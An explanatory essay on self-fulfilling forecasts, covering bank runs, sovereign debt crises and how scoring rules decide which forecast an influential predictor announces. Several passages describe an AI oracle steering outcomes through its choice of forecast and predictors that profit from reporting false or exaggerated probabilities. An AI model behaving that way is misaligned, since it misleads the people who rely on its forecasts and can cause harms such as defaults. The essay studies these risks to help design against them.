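# Which self-fulfilling outcome an influential predictor selects

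## How a believed forecast can have several correct values

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it and act on it. Economists and sociologists have studied such forecasts since the 1920s, usually those about bank runs, prices or elections. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety have recently returned to the subject because a single AI system may answer the same question for many people at once. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if the forecaster announced them. Accuracy alone then can't determine which one to announce, so the choice must depend on something else, perhaps the forecaster's reward, its training history, the information its readers already have, or a rule written beforehand.

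Bank runs are the classic example. In late June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer of New York made public a letter he had written to federal regulators, saying that IndyMac, a $32 billion savings bank in Pasadena, California, "could face a failure" (Los Angeles Times, *Federal regulators seize crippled IndyMac Bank*). Over the next 11 business days depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion. On July 11 the Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's regulator, closed it and cited the run as the immediate cause in *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008). IndyMac had held $19.06 billion in deposits at the end of March, according to The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac’s Failure*, so withdrawals of about 7 per cent were enough to make it fail.

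The regulator had its own reasons for blaming the senator. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) says that the $1.55 billion run affected the timing of the failure, but that the bank was already likely to fail when the letter came out. In March 2008, government analysts had estimated that IndyMac needed between $2 billion and $3.5 billion of new investment to survive. The letter may have changed the date of the failure more than its likelihood. If the chance of failure was already 90 per cent, a warning could have raised it by at most ten percentage points.

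### The reaction function

We can draw a forecast's effect on its own target as a curve. Let p be the announced probability that a bank will fail, and let the reaction function g(p) be the probability that it fails once depositors have heard p and responded. For an event that forecasts cannot affect, g is a flat line. Merton's example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) is Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. The curve slopes upwards for a shaky bank and can slope downwards for road traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the machine-learning work on such feedback, gives the example of a "fastest route" that clogs up because drivers take the advice.

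A forecast is self-fulfilling when

p = g(p),

that is, when the announced number and the resulting number agree. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. On a graph with the announcement along the bottom and the result up the side, the fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal.

This is a little broader than what the sociologist Robert Merton meant when he coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his parable, the Last National Bank was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money, which made the rumour true. Merton defined the prophecy as false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, prefers "false or arbitrary", because it is often hard to say what the truth was before anyone believed anything; the better test is whether a different belief would have created a different reality. This wording fits p = g(p),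 where two incompatible forecasts may both be correct and neither need start out false. Biggs also requires that the people involved mistake cause for effect, but p = g(p) can hold without that mistake. Depositors may understand that the forecast is causing the run and join it anyway.

The phrase is still in use. In June 2026 the economist Robert Shiller warned that fears of AI taking over all human jobs could become self-fulfilling (Cirrone, 2026, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*).

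### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

The dispute over whether forecasts of this kind can be correct began before Merton named them. Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that a forecast published with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, which makes the forecast wrong. He thought the same problem affected predictions about the social world in general.

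Two papers answered this in 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where a poll can send voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes events, but a forecaster might allow for the change in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which have no effect because nobody else sees them, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

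A forecast that influences the outcome can still be correct if g, the function that takes the announced probability p to the resulting probability, is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump. The forecast is correct wherever the graph of g meets the diagonal, the line on which the result equals the announcement. At p = 0, the result cannot be below zero, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At p = 1, the result cannot exceed one, so the curve ends on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal at some point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest trying this with a pencil inside a square, where nobody can join the left edge to the right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once. Morgenstern correctly saw that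 a forecast changes the outcome, but it does not follow that the two can never match.

The proof needs its assumption. Suppose a road jams whenever the announced chance of a jam is below one half, and stays clear otherwise. No single number is correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomize can efficiently overcome this problem, whatever the shape of the reaction. On this road, tossing a coin each day between announcing 0.49 and announcing 0.50 gives an average forecast of 0.495 and a jam on half the days, so the forecaster is right on average to within half a percentage point. This achieves little, since anyone who noticed which number was announced would know whether the road would jam. Perdomo also proves more generally that a forecast can match outcomes in the required statistical sense while explaining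 none of their variation.

A forecaster who knows that a correct forecast exists must still find it, which requires knowing the whole of g, including how far people will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster may therefore never find the correct value. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

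In 1954, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists when people's reactions to it are continuous. The curve of outcomes against forecasts must then touch the diagonal, where the two are equal, at least once. But it can touch the diagonal three times, or thirty, and each of those points is a correct forecast. The proof doesn't establish whether there is only one correct forecast or, if there are several, what determines which one the forecaster announces.

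### A startup with three correct forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example in which the answer to the uniqueness question is plainly no. A founder asks an oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A confident number brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them off. Heitzig gives this reaction a formula, which one can rearrange as

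g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The part after the first p is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is self-fulfilling. If the oracle announces a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance becomes 10 per cent, and the same holds for 80 and 90 per cent.

The three differ in what happens after a small mistake, and the slope of the curve at each crossing measures this. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so an announcement that is off by two points produces a result that is off by only about one. Announce that result next, and the error halves again. At 0.9 the slope is about 0.79 and errors also shrink, though more slowly. These two fixed points are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, and every error comes back a sixth larger than it went in. The forecast of 0.8 is perfectly correct if the oracle hits it exactly, and repeated updating from anywhere nearby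 leads away from it. Such a fixed point is unstable. (A falling curve follows the same rule with the sign of the slope ignored. If the curve falls more steeply than one for one, the errors grow and change sides at each round.)

An unstable point separates starting forecasts that lead to different fixed points. In the startup case, that point is 0.8. If the predictor starts at 0.79 and keeps announcing whatever value its last announcement brought about, its forecasts fall to 0.1. If it starts at 0.81, they rise to 0.9. The set of starting forecasts that lead to the same fixed point is called that point's basin of attraction, so everything below 0.8 is in the basin of 0.1 and everything above it is in the basin of 0.9.

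Heitzig supposes that the company's chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, which seems a natural starting point. If each later announcement accurately reports the chance that the previous one produced, the announcements from there run 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and on down towards 0.1. Together they reduce the founder's chances by three quarters. Something similar may happen to an AI model if its makers keep retraining it on the results of its own forecasts.

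The curve is invented for illustration, and its upper half is sensitive to small changes. Between 0.8 and 0.9 it rises above the diagonal by less than half a percentage point. Suppose the forecast fails to reach some of the people whose response matters, so that 2% of the reaction stays at the baseline of 0.4 whatever the oracle announces. Both optimistic forecasts then stop being correct, and the only correct value is about 0.11. A forecaster could easily be wrong about whether there are three correct values or one.

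### When there is one crossing and when there are several

The number of correct values depends mostly on how strongly people react to the forecast. Suppose that changing the announcement by some amount always changes the result by at most a fraction k of that amount, with k below one. Then there can be only one fixed point. If there were two, p and q, announcing each would produce that same value, so the results would differ by as much as the announcements, which contradicts the assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a counterpart for whole predictive models, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Exactly one model remains the best fit to the data it brings about if the sensitivity of the data to the model is below γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the model's loss curves as its parameters change and β measures how fast the gradient of the loss shifts with the data.

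An S-shaped reaction shows the change from one to several. Take

g(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − ½))),

where k now stands for the strength of the reaction. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is k/4. With k = 2 the slope never exceeds one half and the only correct forecast is 0.5. With k = 6 the middle slope is 1.5, and there are three correct forecasts, at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93, with the middle one unstable. The switch comes at k = 4.

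A strong reaction permits several crossings but doesn't guarantee them. A steep stretch in the wrong place may miss the diagonal, and a curve that falls throughout, as in the traffic case, meets it only once however steep it is. If the outcome always matches the announcement exactly, the curve lies along the diagonal and every forecast is correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use this as a limiting case in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*: the slightest tilt towards one value leaves that value as the only fixed point.

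### Why readers react so strongly

A reaction function is more often steep because readers care what other readers do than because they are gullible. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound still has good reason to withdraw if everyone else is withdrawing. Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. The standard example for trackers is a bank run, and for hermits a traffic jam. A forecast addressed to trackers gives each of them information about the others, so it can change what they do even if it contains no news about the bank.

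Trackers usually have more than one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. The textbook example is the assurance game, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, neither wants to stop, and if both refuse, neither wants to be the only one cooperating. With many depositors, the two equilibria are everyone staying and everyone running. Each has a matching forecast, "no run" or "run", that would prove correct if depositors believed it.

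Schumer defended his letter in remarks that The New York Sun printed, saying "Everything that was talked about in our letter was already public". Even if that is true, the letter could still have mattered. Someone who has read about a bank's bad loans does not know whether other depositors have read about them, or whether those depositors suspect that anyone else has. A senator's published warning comes much closer to making the matter common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. When people are trying to guess one another's next move, this can matter more than what the warning says. The withdrawals at IndyMac do not prove that it did, since they would look the same if many depositors had not heard of the trouble until then.

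A widely trusted forecaster also speaks to everybody at once, and if the outcome responds steeply to the forecast, several forecasts may be correct. The forecaster's selection rule is whatever determines which one it announces. Heitzig regards this choice as the real danger in asking an AI system for forecasts that stay correct once published, because a capable system could learn to steer it towards outcomes the system favours. He proposes that the system report a set of values instead of picking one. But a selection rule need not involve any preference. In the startup case, beginning at 0.4 and updating honestly is a selection rule that picks 0.1, even if nobody wanted that result.

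## Bank runs and debt crises as games with two outcomes

Heitzig invented the startup's curve so that it would have three crossings. In models of bank runs and government debt crises, the curve follows from what each depositor or lender stands to gain by acting on a forecast. The same models also show when a forecast cannot change the outcome.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

The standard account of a bank run comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). People do not know when they will need their savings, so they value an account they can empty at any time, but the bank lends their money out for years. The arrangement works well if only the people who need cash withdraw it.

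Suppose 100 people deposit 1 unit each and the bank puts it all into long-term loans. The loans pay 1.3 per unit at the end, or 0.8 if the bank sells them early. Twenty depositors find they need cash now. The other 80 can withdraw their 1 unit now, or wait and share whatever the bank has at the end.

To pay 20 people, the bank sells 25 units of loans. The remaining 75 grow to 97.5, which gives each of the 80 who waited about 1.22, so they did well to wait. If everyone withdraws, the bank sells all its loans for 80. The first 80 people in the queue get their money, the last 20 get nothing, and anyone who had waited would have got nothing either. In general, if w people withdraw, each person who waits receives

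1.3 × (100 − w/0.8) / (100 − w)

for as long as the bank has loans left. At w = 48 this comes to exactly 1, the same as withdrawing. Waiting pays better below 48 and worse above it.

Depositors have to decide before they see what the others do, so each needs a forecast of w. If they all believe a number below 48, only the 20 who need cash withdraw. If they all believe a number above 48, all 100 do. The self-fulfilling forecasts are therefore 20 per cent and 100 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent would be wrong, because the people who believed it would all run. (At exactly 48 the patient depositors don't mind either way, and the forecast would come true if 28 of those 80 happened to withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig set this case aside as economically meaningless. It is the counterpart of the unstable fixed point in the startup example.)

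Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, uses different numbers for a similar bank and finds a tipping point of 56.25 per cent. The calm forecast in that example is 25 per cent, so beliefs have to change a lot before a run begins. Diamond concludes that the trigger must be close to common knowledge. A newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was inaccurate.

The bank could protect itself a little by keeping 20 units in cash for the withdrawals it expects. The tipping point then rises from 48 to about 58 per cent, but the bank still cannot pay everyone, so 100 per cent remains a correct forecast. It could also promise only 0.8 to anyone who withdraws early. Nobody would then have a reason to run, but depositors would do just as well holding the loans themselves. Diamond and Dybvig show that, in their model, any deposit that is safe from runs gives its owner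 no more ready access to money than the underlying assets do.

The model doesn't determine which forecast people will believe. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that this could depend on anything everyone observes, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or "a negative government forecast". They also list sunspots, the economists' name for random public events that reveal nothing about the bank but that people still use to coordinate. People would still use the bank if they thought a run was possible but sufficiently unlikely.

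### Interest rates and failed bond auctions

Governments usually repay old loans by borrowing again, which economists call rolling over the debt. This makes them vulnerable to forecasts in two ways.

Calvo (1988), in *Servicing the Public Debt*, described a loop in which lenders who fear a default ask for more interest, the higher bill makes default more likely, and the fear turns out to be justified. Ayres, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations*, explain that this loop can arise only if the government chooses how much to raise today and lets lenders set how much it will owe. If the government could fix the future repayment instead, it would in effect choose its own probability of default, so lenders' fears could not make default more likely.

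Suppose a government must raise 1 unit to repay an old loan. The most it can repay next year is 2.5 with probability 0.5, 1.4 with probability 0.4, and 0.5 with probability 0.1. If it owes more than it can repay, it defaults and lenders get nothing. Lenders could earn zero interest elsewhere and only need to break even on average, so if they expect default with probability d, they ask for a repayment of 1/(1 − d). Three different forecasts of d would each prove correct.

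| Forecast chance of default | Repayment lenders ask for | When the government defaults | Resulting chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | Only if it can repay no more than 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Unless it can repay 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | No repayment is high enough, so nobody lends | Always, because it cannot repay the old loan | 1 |

The reaction function here is a step function. Any forecast up to about 0.29 produces a default probability of 0.1, any forecast from there to 0.6 produces 0.5, and anything higher produces certain default. Announcing 0.30 instead of 0.28 therefore raises the country's default probability from 0.1 to 0.5. Lenders are indifferent because they break even at either probability.

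The amount of debt matters too. If the government needed only 0.7, lenders who feared a 50 per cent chance of default would ask for 1.4, which it could repay nine times out of ten, so the forecast of 0.5 would no longer be correct. If it needed more than 1.26, the forecast of 0.1 would also be wrong, and nobody would lend. In Ayres and colleagues' two-period model, too, expectations decide the interest rate only when debt is neither too low nor too high.

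A total refusal to lend works through a separate mechanism, the rollover crisis. In *A self-fulfilling model of Mexico's 1994-95 debt crisis*, Cole and Kehoe define a "crisis zone" of debt levels at which a government would repay its old debt if it could sell new debt and default if it could not. This is possible because the government auctions new bonds before it decides whether to repay old ones. A lender who expects the auction to fail has no reason to bid, because one bid will not prevent a default. Their *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (1998) adds that a government in the crisis zone has good reason to pay down its debt until it leaves the zone.

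Mexico's position that winter fits the description. Aguiar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises, Revisited*, report that the government started 1995 with $8 billion in foreign reserves. Nearly $10 billion of its dollar-linked bonds came due in the first quarter, and another $19 billion before the end of the year. The government had offered $416 million of these bonds at an auction on 27 December 1994 and sold $28 million.

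Calvo suggested a ceiling on interest rates as a possible remedy. In the three-state example, a ceiling of 40 per cent would mean that the forecast of 0.5 was no longer correct, because lenders who believed it would require 100 per cent interest and refuse to lend, which would make default certain. The forecasts of 0.1 and 1 would both remain correct, and breaking the interest-rate loop would not prevent a rollover crisis.

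### The regime-change game

One simple game covers the bank run, the failed auction and the attack on a currency. Many people each decide whether to attack. Depositors attack by withdrawing, lenders by refusing to renew their loans, and currency traders by selling a currency whose value the central bank has promised to defend. Attacking costs c, which lies between 0 and 1, and earns 1 if the status quo falls. The status quo falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ, the underlying strength, or fundamental, of the bank, government or currency.

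Suppose everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1. If everyone attacks, the share attacking is 1, the status quo falls, and each attacker gains 1 − c, while someone who stayed out would have gained nothing. If nobody attacks, the status quo survives, and a lone attacker would lose c. Both patterns are equilibria, so either forecast, "it will fall" or "it will survive", is correct if people believe it.

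If θ is zero or less, the status quo falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is greater than 1, it survives even if everybody does. In both cases the reaction function is flat, so even a widely trusted forecaster can't affect whether the status quo falls. A forecast may still affect when it falls, as Schumer's letter probably did at IndyMac.

For the bank with 100 depositors, θ is 0.35, because waiting is no longer better than withdrawing once 28 of the 80 patient depositors withdraw. We can estimate θ roughly for Mexico by comparing its reserves with its bonds. Its reserves of $8 billion would have run out if more than four fifths of the bondholders due for payment in the first quarter had refused to renew, or if more than about 28 per cent of those due during the whole year had refused. These figures put Mexico inside the critical range, assuming that it could have spent all its reserves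 on the bonds and had no other money.

Inside the range, the same forecasts are correct whatever the value of θ. Someone who believes the status quo will fall with probability p expects to gain p − c by attacking, and so attacks if p is above c. The reaction function therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at c whether θ is 0.05 or 0.95. This implies that a nearly safe government is as exposed to a bad forecast as one close to collapse, which is hard to believe.

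Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) use a simple model in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* to show what determines the width of the range for a bank. Take a bank with 100 in deposits, 20 in cash and 100 in loans. It needs 80 from its loans to repay everybody, so it is insolvent if they return less than 0.8 per unit. Suppose closing the bank destroys a fifth of the loans' value. The bank can then survive any run only if the loans would otherwise have returned at least 1.0 per unit. Between 0.8 and 1.0, it is solvent if depositors stay but fails if they run. This range would not exist if closing the bank destroyed no value.

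In this simplified game, people either attack or don't, and the status quo either falls or stands. This leaves out the middle forecast of the debt example, in which everyone lends at a very high interest rate and the government defaults half the time.

### The dispute over whether crises are self-fulfilling

Real banks and governments may seldom be in the critical range, and some economists doubt that multiple outcomes exist even there. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) object that these models don't explain why confidence turns to panic or why weak banks should suffer more panics than strong ones. They attribute the multiple outcomes to two convenient assumptions, that everyone knows θ exactly and that everyone is certain what the others will do in equilibrium. If each person instead observes θ with a small private error, only one outcome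 may remain.

Morris and Shin's argument also makes it harder to tell from data whether weak fundamentals or self-fulfilling beliefs cause crises. People have most reason to doubt one another when a bank is weak, so self-fulfilling runs would also cluster at weak banks rather than strike at random. A correlation between weakness and collapse is therefore no evidence against self-fulfilling runs.

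The best-known case for self-fulfilling crises is the euro area in 2012. Italy and Spain had long paid almost the same interest as the safest euro governments, but by that summer they were paying over 5 percentage points more. In July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes". In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme under which it stood ready to buy the bonds of troubled governments. The gap, or spread, fell below 2 points in most of the affected countries, although the ECB bought no bonds under the programme. Ayres and colleagues note that Draghi explicitly defended the policy by arguing that the high rates might be self-fulfilling.

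Spreads may also have fallen because investors thought that the governments were in real trouble and that the ECB would now pay for it. Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, tried to distinguish the two explanations by looking at the length of Italy's loans. A government that fears a failed auction has reason to borrow for longer, so that less debt comes due at once. If the economy itself is in trouble, short loans are more attractive, because they restrain future governments and so lenders charge less for them. Italy's debt became considerably shorter during the crisis. Long loans had also become more expensive for other reasons, but in Bocola and Dovis's model this was not enough to account for the change. They estimate that fear of a rollover crisis made up 13 per cent of Italy's spread on average between 2008 and 2012, or about half a point of a four-point spread.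 Spreads also fell further after the ECB's announcement than removing that fear would explain, which suggests that investors were counting on a bailout.

This estimate depends on the model being right about why governments choose short or long loans. It also covers only rollover crises, and Bocola and Dovis say that their analysis does not address the interest-rate loop. Most of the recent work that finds a large role for beliefs concerns that loop. *Slow Moving Debt Crises* (Lorenzoni and Werning, 2019) shows that the loop can unfold over years. Fear of a distant default raises interest rates, the extra interest adds to the debt, and the debt eventually makes default likely. Someone who had forecast the default at the start would look farsighted. Lorenzoni and Werning also find conditions under which only one outcome is possible, including low debt, long loans, and a budget that responds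 strongly enough when debt rises.

Ayres and colleagues tried to measure how strong the loop was in Argentina and Spain. They estimated how economies switch between long periods of growth and long periods of stagnation, and found that beliefs could set off a crisis almost only during stagnation. Within those periods the effect was very large. When they made lenders to their simulated Argentina more optimistic and changed nothing else, it went from defaulting repeatedly to hardly ever defaulting. But they had assumed that lenders were more pessimistic about Argentina than about Spain, so their results show that beliefs could explain the difference between the two countries, not that they did.

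In the simulated Spain, the high interest rates never appear because the government sees that borrowing more could expose it to them and cuts back first. Aguiar and colleagues found something similar in their model of rollover crises. When a crisis could only mean a complete failure to sell bonds, the government avoided dangerous levels of debt and almost never defaulted. The researchers then added uncertainty between the auction and repayment, for instance about the size of a bailout. This allowed a third outcome, in which lenders buy the bonds at a heavy discount because they are unsure about repayment. Defaults became five times as frequent and spreads 25 times as volatile as in the standard model. A self-fulfilling forecast can thus affect what a government does even if no one observes it coming true, which is another reason the historical record is hard to interpret.

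The record for banks is much longer. Correia, Luck and Verner used large language models to search old newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, a period that ended just as federal deposit insurance was beginning. Earlier researchers had mostly studied banks that failed, so they missed the runs that banks survived, which were the majority. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 per cent of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

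They also identified 53 runs on federally chartered banks that newspapers had attributed to misinformation or confusion. These are the closest real cases to the pure panic in Diamond and Dybvig's model, where a run always destroys the bank. Only 11 per cent of them, about six, ended in failure, and those banks were already weak or fraudulent. The survivors used defences that the model leaves out, such as borrowing from other banks, getting fresh money from their owners, or closing temporarily and reopening after an inspection.

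This is strong evidence against the idea that a false rumour can bring down any bank, but it is less informative about weak banks. Four in ten of the weakest banks survived their runs, so weakness alone did not determine whether a bank failed, and we cannot tell from the newspapers how many of the others would have survived if depositors had stayed calm. Correia and colleagues think that a run may determine when a weak bank fails and how much damage the failure does. A widely trusted forecaster would therefore have little power over a sound bank and possibly a good deal over a weak one.

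### Removing the run without choosing a forecast

A regulator's announcement that there will be no bank run can prevent one only if people believe it. Diamond and Dybvig studied measures that change what depositors gain by running, so that the regulator doesn't have to persuade depositors about what other people will do.

The simplest way to prevent a run is for the bank to stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals. If the bank with 100 depositors closes its counter after the first 20, its remaining loans will pay 1.22 to everyone who waits, however many people are queuing outside. Patient depositors then have no reason to join the queue, so the bank never has to turn anyone away. But a real bank does not know in advance how many people will need cash. If 30 do and the counter closes after 20, ten of them go without.

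Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises that depositors will receive what the bank owes them, no matter how many withdraw. In the example, a run by all 100 would leave the government owing money to the last 20 in the queue. But waiting now pays better than withdrawing, whatever the others do, so only the 20 who need cash withdraw and the government pays nothing. The reaction function becomes a flat line at 20 per cent, so a forecast of 100 per cent, which would have been correct without insurance, is now wrong. In the regime-change game, the guarantee has pushed θ above 1. Diamond and Dybvig argue that governments are better placed than private insurers to give such a guarantee, because they can raise taxes if they have to honour it, while an insurance company would have to hold large reserves to be believed.

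Milder measures may only shift the range of bank returns in which both outcomes are possible. In a model by Morris and Shin, that range runs from 0 to 1, with returns measured on a logarithmic scale. A 10 per cent fee for early withdrawal moves it to between about −0.11 and 0.89. Banks with returns above the new range but below 1 become safe from runs. Those with returns between about −0.11 and 0, which would certainly have collapsed without the fee, can now survive if their depositors stay calm.

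A central bank can also act as lender of last resort, lending to banks or buying their assets when nobody else will. If it were always willing to pay 1 per unit for the loans that otherwise fetch 0.8, waiting would always pay 1.3 and no one would run. Diamond and Dybvig point out that this is equivalent to insurance only if the bank's assets are safe. If they are risky and the central bank must always help, banks have an incentive to gamble, and to make the same gambles as each other so that they are all rescued together. Insurance can create a similar incentive, but the government can protect a failed bank's depositors and still punish its owners and managers.

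When a central bank can choose whether to help, depositors have to guess what it will do, and their doubts can start a run. Diamond and Dybvig give the example of the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent little to struggling banks. Mexico's creditors had similar doubts in January 1995, while the US Congress resisted the Clinton administration's first rescue proposal. Anyone forecasting that month whether Mexico would default also had to forecast whether it would be rescued, and an alarming enough forecast might have made a rescue more likely.

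## What a reward for accuracy selects

The models of banks and government debt allow several self-fulfilling forecasts but don't specify which one a forecaster will announce. That may depend on how the forecaster is rewarded. Forecasters are usually rewarded through a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a score from the announced probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their average score by announcing a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if announcing any other probability lowers their average score.

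Two strictly proper scoring rules are in common use. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability p for an event receives a loss of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty about the wrong outcome. Developers use the logarithmic rule to train large language models to predict text.

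Suppose the event's true chance is q. The average Brier loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. This second term is zero when the outcome is certain and highest, at 0.25, when the chances are even. An honest forecaster removes the error by announcing p = q but cannot reduce the unpredictability.

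This guarantee assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it openly in 1956. If the announcement does move the event, q becomes g(p) and the loss becomes

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

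The forecaster can now also lower its loss by making the event easier to predict.

### The most predictable outcome scores best

A self-fulfilling forecast has zero error, so its loss is p(1 − p). In the example of the government that must roll over its debt, the three self-fulfilling forecasts of default have the following losses.

| Forecast chance of default | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
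| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster that accounts for its own influence and maximizes its score will announce that default is certain. Lenders then refuse to lend, the government defaults, and the forecaster gets a perfect score. Calvo's ceiling on interest rates would not prevent this, because it rules out only the forecast of 0.5.

The reward favours predictable outcomes, which need not be disasters. If a central bank prevented a total refusal to lend, the best remaining forecast would be 0.1. Weak banks may be another exception. In the American newspaper records, 59 per cent of the weakest banks that suffered a run went on to fail. A correct forecast of 0.59 would lose 0.24 on average, almost as much as a coin toss. If only one in ten of those banks would have failed had depositors stayed calm (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), a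 forecast of 0.1 would lose 0.09 on average, and a forecaster seeking accuracy would choose it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For a yes-or-no event, the self-fulfilling forecast that scores best under any strictly proper rule is always the highest or the lowest. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, which treat the two outcomes alike, it is the one furthest from one half.

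A designer can change which forecast the rule favors. Suppose the forecaster's loss is the usual Brier loss plus a fixed penalty of 1 if the government defaults. The rule is still strictly proper in the ordinary sense, because a forecaster with no influence over default can't avoid the penalty by lying. For the three debt forecasts, however, the expected losses become 0.19, 0.75 and 1, so the best announcement is now 0.1. Somebody has to decide in advance which outcome is worse, which is easy here but hard in many other cases. Rubi and Johannes object in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that asking an oracle to pick the better forecast brings back the problem of specifying what people value, which its builders had hoped to avoid by making a system that only answers questions.

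Sometimes both outcomes score equally well. In the regime-change game, when θ is between 0 and 1, a trusted forecast of collapse is certain to come true and so is a trusted forecast of survival, so both have zero loss. Very small differences could then decide which one the forecaster announces. If forecasts of collapse came true 99 per cent of the time and forecasts of survival 98 per cent, the losses would be about 0.01 and 0.02, and the forecaster would announce collapse to reduce its loss by 0.01. If the tie is exact, the choice might depend on which answer the system happens to consider first, or on which answer makes its other forecasts easier. Rubi and Johannes consider the second tie-breaker possible but unlikely.

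### Why the best report may be false

So far the forecaster has chosen among correct forecasts, but the score does not restrict it to those. In Heitzig's startup example, two false forecasts have a lower Brier loss than any correct one. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct, and each has a loss of 0.09. If the oracle instead announces that success is impossible, the true chance of success becomes 5 per cent and the loss is 0.05. If it announces that success is certain, the true chance becomes 95 per cent and the loss is again 0.05.

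The logarithmic rule excludes these two announcements because it gives an infinite penalty for a wrong claim of certainty. The best-scoring report under this rule is about 0.975, which produces a true chance of about 0.944. The best pessimistic report, about 0.02, scores slightly worse. Switching from one standard scoring rule to the other would therefore break the tie in the founder's favour, even if whoever chose the rule had no opinion about the company.

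When a forecaster moves its announcement slightly away from a fixed point, predictability changes in proportion to the move, but the squared error is much smaller than the move. A small exaggeration therefore increases the expected reward, unless the reaction function is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly one half. In the debt example, the reaction function consists of flat steps, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

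*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses a forecast that pulls the true probability part of the way towards itself. Suppose an event would have an 80 per cent chance without a forecast, and an announcement moves that chance a quarter of the way to the announced number. Announcing 80 per cent would be correct, but the quadratic rule gives the highest expected score for announcing 95 per cent, which raises the true chance to only about 84 per cent. If the chance without a forecast is below one half, the announcement with the highest expected score is too low.

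Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a reaction function that has only one fixed point, and at that point the forecaster would rather report something else. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, except for reports of complete certainty.

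How large are the errors? For the quadratic rule, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½),

where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The error equals the slope times the report's distance from one half. In Chan's case that is 0.25 × 0.45, or about 11 percentage points. It can never exceed half the steepest slope, so a forecaster that moves events by a quarter of what it announces may be wrong by up to 12.5 points. The corresponding limit for the logarithmic rule is about 5.6 points. These are the bounds of Oesterheld and colleagues, restated for a single probability. Their simulations of yes-or-no events reached the limits whenever the slope was one half or less.

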